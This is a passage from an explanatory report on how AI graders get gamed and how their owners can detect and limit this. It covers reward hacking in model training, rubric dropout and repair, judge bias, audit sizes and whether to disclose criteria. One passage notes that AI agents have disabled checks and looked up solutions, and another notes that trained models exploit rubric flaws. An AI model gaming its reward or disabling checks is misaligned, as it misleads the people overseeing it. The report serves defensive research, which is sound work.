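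Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 pieces of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for any sign that it had noticed the notes, and found none. This result is hard to accept as it stands, because the search terms included words as common as "consequence" and "production", which should turn up by chance in so many discussions of harmful text. The study also left out the leading commercial models. Even so, an owner loses nothing by leaving the consequences out of the reference grader's instructions.

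Graders that can inspect the work in detail can also be influenced. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that telling such graders the work had a particular fault swayed them far more than asking them to check for it. The effect was largest when the statement appeared to come from an expert. On four of five sets of tasks, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success, but the reverse was true on SWE-bench Verified. A reference grader therefore shouldn't see the first grader's verdict or the author's assessment of the work.

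Newer models still have these weaknesses. Across twelve tests of bias in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the typical 2026 language-model grader changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for the older GPT-4o.

### Rewriting work with its content fixed

To find out how much a grader rewards polish, the owner could have a language model polish a submission and see how far the score moves. But the model may change other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o almost always corrects spelling mistakes, whatever rewrite they asked for. Their solution is to rewrite twice:

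effect of polish = score of polished rewrite − score after rewriting it back to plain

Suppose a plain memo scores 0.50, its polished version 0.62, and the polished version rewritten back to plain 0.55. Comparing the two rewrites puts the effect of polish at 0.07. This is a better estimate than the 0.12 difference between the original and the polished version, because both rewrites have corrected spelling. The method works if both rewrites make the same incidental changes and those changes add the same amount to each score. Someone also has to check that the rewrites kept the content, since the model that rewrote scientific papers added some made-up results.

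The owner can then estimate how much polish contributed to the rise in scores. If polish adds 0.07 to a memo's score and the share of polished memos grew from 20% to 90%, polish explains about 0.7 × 0.07 = 0.05 of the 0.30 rise in the grader's scores. The reference grader should mark the same rewrites. If polish raises its marks by 0.03, about 0.02 of the confirmed gain is also due to polish. The test covers only the features the owner thinks to vary, so it can't rule out other tricks.

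### Comparing those who face the grader with those who do not

Work can improve for reasons unrelated to the AI grader. Suppose the reference grader's average rises from 0.50 to 0.60 in departments that have the AI grader and from 0.50 to 0.56 in those that don't. The AI grader then accounts for 0.04 of the confirmed 0.10 gain. If staff in the second group expect to face the AI grader soon, they may adapt too, and the comparison will then understate its effect.

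*Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021) compares hospitals that faced incentives of different sizes under an American programme that penalizes hospitals when too many patients return after discharge. The hospitals' responses accounted for two thirds of the fall in readmissions, and deaths from heart attacks also fell. Better care explained about half of the fall in readmissions, and the rest came from hospitals being more selective about which returning patients they admitted.

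Even when every party faces the grader, its owner can find out which ones game it most. Chang and colleagues give an example of two insurers. The first reports that 10% of its members are ill when 5% truly are, and the second reports 14% when 12% are. The second reports more illness but exaggerates less, and would have reported only about 7% for the first insurer's members. They proved that comparing what insurers would report for the same members ranks the insurers correctly by their willingness to game.

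The proof assumes that all insurers face the same rewards and similar costs, and that the data include every relevant difference between their members. It gives only a ranking, so even the insurer ranked worst might be nearly honest. An owner could use the ranking to decide whom to investigate first.

### How many pieces to audit

An audit of a random sample can estimate how common gaming is. If each audit is reliable, the chance of missing every case is

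chance of missing all = (1 − share of work that is gamed)^(number of audits)

If 1% of accepted work is gamed, 100 audits will miss every case 37% of the time, and 300 will miss every case about 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one case, auditors need about 3 divided by the share of gamed work. If 0.1% is gamed, they need 3,000 audits. If a trick appears in one of every 100,000 training answers, they need about 300,000, so audits are unlikely to catch it before training makes it common.

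Real auditors also make mistakes. Suppose an auditor is about as accurate as Jacob and Levitt's test for cheating teachers, catching 60% of cases and wrongly flagging 2% of honest work. Then 300 audits would have a 16% chance of missing every case, instead of 5%, and would produce about eight flags on average, six of them false.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such error rates into its estimates instead of treating a judge's verdicts as correct. The simplest correction is

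share gamed = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, auditors would flag 2.58% of the work on average, and the formula gives (0.0258 − 0.02)/(0.60 − 0.02) = 0.01, the true share. But with only 300 audits, the estimate would typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points, which is more than the true share. Having a second expert check every flag would remove most of the false alarms, which would help more than a modest increase in the number of audits.

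The owner can also audit suspicious work to catch more offenders, but should keep those cases out of the estimate. Auditing some rejected work will show whether the grader turns away good submissions. Outcomes can replace expert opinion when they arrive soon enough, as they do for bug fixes but not for housing forecasts.

### When clear writing is part of the quality

Human reference graders reward presentation too. For *Writing Matters* (2023), Feld, Lines and Ross had professional editors improve the writing of 30 economics papers by doctoral students, who checked that the meaning hadn't changed. Thirty economists, who didn't know about the editing, each judged five original papers and the edited versions of five others. They rated the edited papers 0.4 points higher on an 11-point scale and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference. They spent a median of 4.5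 minutes on each paper, so a careful referee might be less affected.

Whether this gain is improvement depends on what the score is for. A conference wants papers that its audience can follow, so clearer writing makes a paper better for that purpose. An engineer checking the calculations for a bridge should give no credit for clearer writing. The owner should decide what the score is for before looking at the results, because afterwards it would be tempting to count whatever increased as quality.

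If clarity does count, the owner can test whether rewriting improved it by giving one group of readers the original and another the rewritten version. Both groups answer questions about the content and look for a planted error. The rewriting has helped if the second group does better, but not if it is only more confident. Feld and colleagues cite an experiment in which better-written abstracts increased both students' understanding and their confidence, so the test should measure the two separately.

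If clarity doesn't count, the grader's owner can tell it to ignore presentation, but should first test that instruction on pairs of answers that experts have already ranked, to check that the grader still picks the better one. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, found that instructions to ignore features such as citation formatting and source labels can reduce bias but also make graders worse at telling good answers from weaker ones.

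## Designing a grader that will be adapted to

A grader's owner who has measured gaming still has to reduce it, by changing either the grader or the rules around it. Every available method has drawbacks, and some that work on people have no effect on a model in training.

### Publishing or withholding the criteria

The law partly settles whether to disclose how a grader works. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems that use their data. Disclosure is fairer, because insiders tend to learn a secret rule first, and a rejected applicant who doesn't know the criteria can't show that the grader misapplied them. Secrecy also leaves room for false rumours.

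The main argument against disclosure is that it makes gaming easier. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study from Colombia, where local officials learned the rule that decided who qualified for a public programme. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. But secret rules can be discovered too. A later version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), retells a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who spent months testing a lender's algorithm with 30 SIM cards. Once he had worked out how it approved loans, he took $30,000 in a day.

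The same researchers measured how much is lost by disclosing a grader's formula, in a field experiment in Nairobi with 1,557 smartphone owners. They built an app that recorded how people used their phones, as many Kenyan lenders do to calculate credit scores. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app offered cash. One weekly challenge paid up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) if the app predicted from a participant's phone use that they had a high income. Some participants saw only this description of the challenge. Others also saw the formula, which might add 5 shillings for every 10 calls and subtract 1 for every 10 texts, and could try out different numbers in a calculator.

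When participants saw the formula, 75% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction that it rewarded. Participants who didn't see it still changed their behaviour, but often guessed wrong. Only 39% of their estimated changes went in the rewarded direction, and 21% were significant changes in the wrong direction. With a standard formula, the typical error in the payments was 23% larger when participants could see it.

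Companies that keep a rule secret often retrain it as people adapt. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case in which retraining never settled on a stable rule. Each retrained rule fitted the latest data well, but its squared error exceeded 1,000 once people responded to it. The rules alternated between giving one easily faked feature a lot of weight and giving it little or none. A rule that allowed for faking from the start had a squared error of about 7. The researchers chose the numbers to illustrate severe damage, so the example doesn't show how often retraining fails.

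The owner of an AI grader can publish the criteria without publishing the grader. A rubric shows honest authors what to work on, but it doesn't reveal that the model also rewards long or confident answers, and someone who wants to exploit that has to test drafts on the model. If people can meet the criteria only by doing the work, the owner can reasonably publish the rubric and the reasons for each decision, and withhold the prompt and the choice of model. Withholding these gives limited protection, because tricks tuned to one model often work on others.

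### Drawing the test at random

A school can publish its syllabus but keep the exam questions secret. Truong and colleagues analyse a similar arrangement for AI benchmarks, where the evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. They prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome in this situation. There could always be an important task outside the set on which the top-scoring model does badly, and the developer would have no reason to fix that weakness.

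Suppose the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private collection. The developer does best by weighting each task by how likely it seems to come up. The loss to society, compared with the best possible model, is then limited:

loss ≤ 4B × TV

B is the largest difference between any two models on a single task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the gaps between the probability the developer assigns to each task and the weight that task deserves. If three tasks deserve weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the developer assigns them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, TV is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.4B. The loss can never exceed B, so the formula is informative only when TV is below 0.25.

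Random draws help because the developer is uncertain what the evaluator might test. If the full list were public, a developer who cared only about its average score would prepare for a random draw just as it would for a test of everything. An owner whose AI grader can check every published criterion cheaply therefore gains little by checking a random half. Random draws are more useful when the items are secret or when each check is expensive, as with expert audits.

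Secret items become known as the evaluator uses them. If n tasks matter and the developer has seen m drawn, the limit becomes

loss ≤ 4B × m/(m + n)

With 100 tasks and five drawn each round, the limit is 0.19B after one round, 0.52B after three and 0.92B after six. After seven rounds it exceeds B and guarantees nothing. A weekly leaderboard would reach that point in under two months.

The guarantee ends at this point, but developers may not specialize much until long after. In a simulation with 400 tasks from a real benchmark, leakage caused a loss of at most about 0.006, compared with model scores of roughly 0.25 to 0.55 on the same scale. The formula also assumes that the developer knows every relevant task and starts with accurate beliefs about how much each one matters.

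Drawing fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes scores noisier. Drawing 20 instead of five would halve the random error, but the guarantee would end in the second round.

The evaluator therefore has to renew the test with kinds of tasks it has neglected, which the evaluator can find through user complaints and reviews of what the test covers. New questions of the same kinds aren't enough, because the developer has learned which kinds to expect. Suppose each round replaces a fixed share of the test and makes older observations useless to the same extent. With five draws a round and 100 relevant tasks, the guarantee then lasts indefinitely only if that share is above 15%. This would be hard in practice. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

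Private tests are also harder for outsiders to check. If the grader is grading people, everyone in the same round should be graded on the same randomly drawn criteria, or some will get easier criteria by luck.

### Giving less weight to what is easy to fake

The Nairobi researchers also designed a formula to keep working when everyone could read it. They measured how easily people could change each recorded behaviour, then gave less weight to those that were easy to change.

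To measure this, they spent several weeks paying participants randomly chosen amounts for single behaviours, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. In their model,

change in behaviour = reward per action / cost of faking

The estimated cost of faking was 0.035 for a text sent, 0.48 for a call made and 1.11 for a call received. A reward of one cent per action would therefore produce about 29 extra texts a week, two extra calls made and 0.9 extra calls received. The paper's 2026 online appendix lists dozens more behaviours. The cost of getting one more person to text you, for example, was 6.04, more than 170 times that of sending a text.

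The researchers then looked for the weights that would predict best after people had responded to them. In the income formula, this cut the penalty for each text sent from 0.40 to 0.11 cents, but cut the reward for each call made only from 0.63 to 0.54 cents. The table shows the typical error in the payments across all the challenges.

| Formula | Kept secret | Shown to participants |
|---|---|---|
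| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Allowing for faking | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23%, while the new formula's error when disclosed was only 9.3% above that of the standard formula kept secret. The new formula also did no worse than the standard one when both were secret. It may be fairer as well, because people differ in how well they can game a rule. Participants at the 90th percentile could change their behaviour about twice as easily as those at the 10th, and a formula that relies on easily faked features partly rewards that ability.

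The experiment is unusual because it tested such a formula on people with money at stake, but the formulas were poor predictors from the start. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. Participants also faked much less than the model predicted. Once they could see the standard formula, its error was $4.64, not the predicted $7.78. Someone applying for a large loan would have more reason to fake. The estimates also changed between versions of the paper, and the 2023 version, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, put the losses from disclosure at 17% and 6%.

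Few owners could run an experiment like this, but they may be able to ask people instead. The appendix also tests weights based on people's answers to hypothetical questions about changing their behaviour. For income, the predicted error under disclosure was $3.64 with these weights, compared with $3.59 using the experiment's costs and $3.88 for a standard formula. For intelligence, the survey brought no improvement. The method also doesn't need repeated observations of each person, since using only one week of data per participant gave almost the same costs on average.

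A more serious objection is that every change in behaviour counts as faking in the model. A scientist who learns that an AI reviewer checks for errors in proofs can correct an error in an afternoon, which improves the paper. Lowering the weight on everything that is easy to change would discourage such improvements. The owner should lower the weight only on features that people can improve without doing better work, such as polish. Rewarding features that are hard to fake can also be unfair, since applicants can't change where they used to work or study.

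### Protecting a training reward

A model in training finds cheap tricks through trial and error, so developers have tried to make the reward itself a less stable target. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random part of each rubric at every training step:

reward = weight of kept criteria that the answer meets / weight of all kept criteria

The grader scores all answers to the same question on the same kept criteria, so the comparison stays fair. On average, dropout pushes the model in the same direction as the full rubric would, but it adds noise, especially to the scores of answers that do well because of a single criterion. The noise should slow the spread of a trick that satisfies one criterion more than it slows broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition rather than an established explanation.

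They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference grader on separate medical and science tests. The table shows the reference grader's scores for the largest model, which had 8 billion parameters. "Late" is the average over the last 200 of 600 steps.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
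| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout helped mainly by slowing the decline, but much of it remained. The science score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping early would have helped more. The best version from the run without dropout scored 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout.

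To find that version, the developer needs a reference grader. Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini for the same amount of text, but the developer needs to run it only on occasional test sets, whereas the training grader has to score every answer. Early stopping fails when a trick also raises the reference grader's scores, as the Llama model's refusals did, because those scores then show no peak.

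Dropout takes almost no extra work, so it is worth combining with early stopping. The gains were smaller or absent in some runs with smaller models, and dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Duplicate criteria also weaken dropout, because if two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together improved the results further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones lowered the late medical score to 27.0. The researchers ran each set-up once, so small differences could be due to chance.

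Dropout and early stopping don't fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such faults before training begins. One AI agent writes a bad answer that still meets every criterion. Asked for the capital of France, for example, it might correctly name Paris but say that the city is in Asia. A separate judge confirms the flaw, another agent revises the rubric, and the system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks. This continues for up to seven rounds.

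Across nine test sets, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model had written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking agent described possible flaws without writing out a bad answer. People who write rubrics for staff or applicants could use the same test by trying to write a bad submission that gets full marks.

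Repairing the rubrics used in training helped one model more than another. On one test that corrects for length, a 3-billion-parameter model won 15.6% of its comparisons before training, 18.2% after training with unrepaired rubrics and 24.3% after training with repaired ones. For a newer 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%, so repair added little. These results come from finished models, so they are only indirect evidence that repair prevents reward hacking. The judge that confirms flaws is also a language model, and its mistakes can end up in the rubric.

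*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) shows how badly a model-written rubric can fail. It uses questions that the supplied evidence can't answer, such as the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. One rubric included a criterion that gave full credit for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials existed. An answer asserting this figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining the lack of evidence scored 36.

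With rubrics written by eleven models, a dishonest answer scored at least as well as the honest one on 8% to 26% of 150 such questions, depending on the model. Adding guidance against this to the prompt didn't eliminate the problem. The exact rates are uncertain, because changing only how dishonesty was judged raised one model's rate on 45 hard questions from 33% to as high as 76%. Dishonest answers never succeeded against rubrics built from a checked list of permitted and forbidden claims, but this result was partly guaranteed because the same lists determined which answers counted as dishonest.

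Some ways of gaming a grader appear only after a model has trained for a while. Systems such as EvoRubrics, which Qin and colleagues cite, therefore revise the rubric as the model learns. The over-optimization formula gives this approach some theoretical support, but it describes reward models rather than rubrics. A changing rubric makes scores from different stages of training hard to compare, so the developer would still need a fixed reference grader.

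A stronger training grader gives the model fewer errors to exploit, but it also follows a bad rubric more closely, as in the earlier medical experiment where answers became longer and less accurate. A developer should therefore fix the rubric before moving to a stronger grader.

### Rules around the grader

An owner can also combine several graders. If a trick raises one of three graders' marks by 3 points and leaves the others unchanged, the average rises by 1 point, while the median usually rises less or not at all. But the graders have to differ, and leading language models share many errors, so adding a person or a test that runs code will often help more than adding another language model. The owner should also keep one good grader out of the panel as the reference grader.

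Human audits are affordable if AI does the rest of the grading. At the prices in the captioning experiment, having ChatGPT grade every caption and the graduate students check a random 5% would cost about 8 cents a caption, roughly a twentieth of the price of having the students grade them all.

To deter gaming, rare audits need large penalties. Suppose auditors check 5% of submissions and recognize 60% of the gamed ones, so that someone who games has a 3% chance of being caught. Gaming then pays on average unless

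0.03 × penalty > 0.97 × gain

The penalty therefore has to be more than 32 times the gain. If auditors check half of all submissions instead, the chance rises to 30% and a penalty of 2.3 times the gain is enough, but the audits cost ten times as much. Large penalties also make false alarms more harmful. If auditors wrongly flag 2% of the honest work they check, auditing 5% of 10,000 honest submissions produces about ten false accusations.

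A second expert should therefore confirm each case before anyone imposes a penalty. The owner should also penalize only provable conduct that the rules clearly forbid, such as inventing data. Otherwise, honest authors might avoid writing clearly for fear that it looks like gaming. ICML penalized AI reviews that its rules clearly forbade, but the penalties also fell on co-authors who had done nothing wrong. When outcomes arrive soon enough, they can serve as the audit, as when a bug fix fails and the city traces the failure to a particular patch.

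Appeals help the owner find marks that are too low, because people whose good work gets a low mark have a reason to complain and usually know the evidence. Nobody appeals against a mark that is too high, so an owner who corrected the grader only in response to appeals would gradually make it too lenient. Appeals also favour those with time and staff, and repeated rounds can become expensive, as they have in the AI-assisted disputes between American hospitals and insurers. A person who hasn't seen the AI's mark should decide each appeal, and the owner should also check a random sample of high marks.

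Limiting queries reduces how much people can learn from the grader. An author who scores 20 drafts and submits the best gains about 1.9 standard deviations of the drafts' scores, compared with about 0.6 for an author with two drafts. But authors can often buy access to a similar model, and a limit per account doesn't stop someone like the fraudster with 30 SIM cards. A limit also takes away useful feedback. One compromise is to offer unlimited written comments without a score and use a different grader for the decision.

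Limits on submissions, like those at AAAI and the US National Institutes of Health, are easier to enforce when the grader's owner knows who is applying. But they restrict researchers who have more good ideas than the limit allows.

The owner can also stop using the score for some decisions. If Campbell was right, this reduces the pressure to distort the score as well as the damage when it is wrong. The owner could begin by giving scores only to the people who did the work. The Ontario hospitals improved after confidential feedback and did not improve further after publication. This suggests that confidential scores can be enough to improve work, although medicine was also improving generally.

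Keeping the score out of a decision works only if the people who decide don't rely on it anyway, so they should record their own view before they see the score, as AAAI's reviewers now do. When AI chooses which submissions people read, it alone decides the outcome of the rest, so reviewers should read a random sample of those too.

### Choosing measures for each kind of work

The table lists the measures in the order in which an owner should consider them.

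| Work | Measures, in order | When the AI grader shouldn't decide |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 1. Publish the criteria. 2. Give authors AI comments without a score. 3. Have reviewers assess the paper before they see the AI review. 4. Audit a random sample for invented results. 5. Limit submissions per author. | Acceptance and grants, as long as AI reviewers judge novelty and importance poorly |
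| Code | 1. Run tests that the author can't see or alter. 2. Have a different model review what the tests miss. 3. Have a maintainer read a random sample and every security-critical change. 4. Trace later failures back to the patch and correct the grader. | Changes that could do serious harm before anyone notices a fault |
| Policy advice | 1. Publish criteria that reward stating uncertainty. 2. Use AI to check sources and arithmetic. 3. Have an expert judge the advice without seeing the AI's mark. 4. Record forecasts and compare them with outcomes. | The choice between policies |
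| Training reward | 1. Attack and repair the rubric. 2. Use the strongest affordable grader. 3. Drop criteria at random. 4. Score saved versions with a reference grader and keep the best. 5. Have experts read answers throughout training. | Which version to release |

For code, hidden tests come first because they take few resources to run and a confident explanation can't change their results. They need more protection when an AI agent writes the code, since agents have disabled checks and looked up solutions. Having a second model review the code matters because the product that wrote it often reviews it too.

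The AI grader has the smallest role in policy advice because nobody can check the advice for years. The grader can still find a wrong sum or a missing source, but it will usually take an expert to notice an omission like the one in the housing memo.

People can't score a million answers, so the AI grader has to supply the reward in training. The developer can still keep the decision to release a model separate from that reward, and should base it on checks that measure different things. By contrast, the user trial of OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update measured much the same thing as the reward used to train it.

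Some decisions are unsuitable for an AI grader, whatever the safeguards. Decisions about welfare benefits are one example, because a wrong refusal does serious harm and many applicants can't manage without the money while they appeal. An AI grader is also unsuitable when a trick can raise the score on every criterion with less effort than honest work. In that case, the grader's owner first has to find something better to measure.

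Human reviewers often disagree, so keeping them in charge isn't automatically better. An owner who is unsure which to use can run the AI grader alongside human decisions for a round without using its scores, then compare both with outcomes or with a careful expert review. A good result would show only that the grader works before anyone has adapted to it, so the owner should then let it decide a small, randomly chosen share of cases, tell the people concerned, and repeat the comparison before extending its use.
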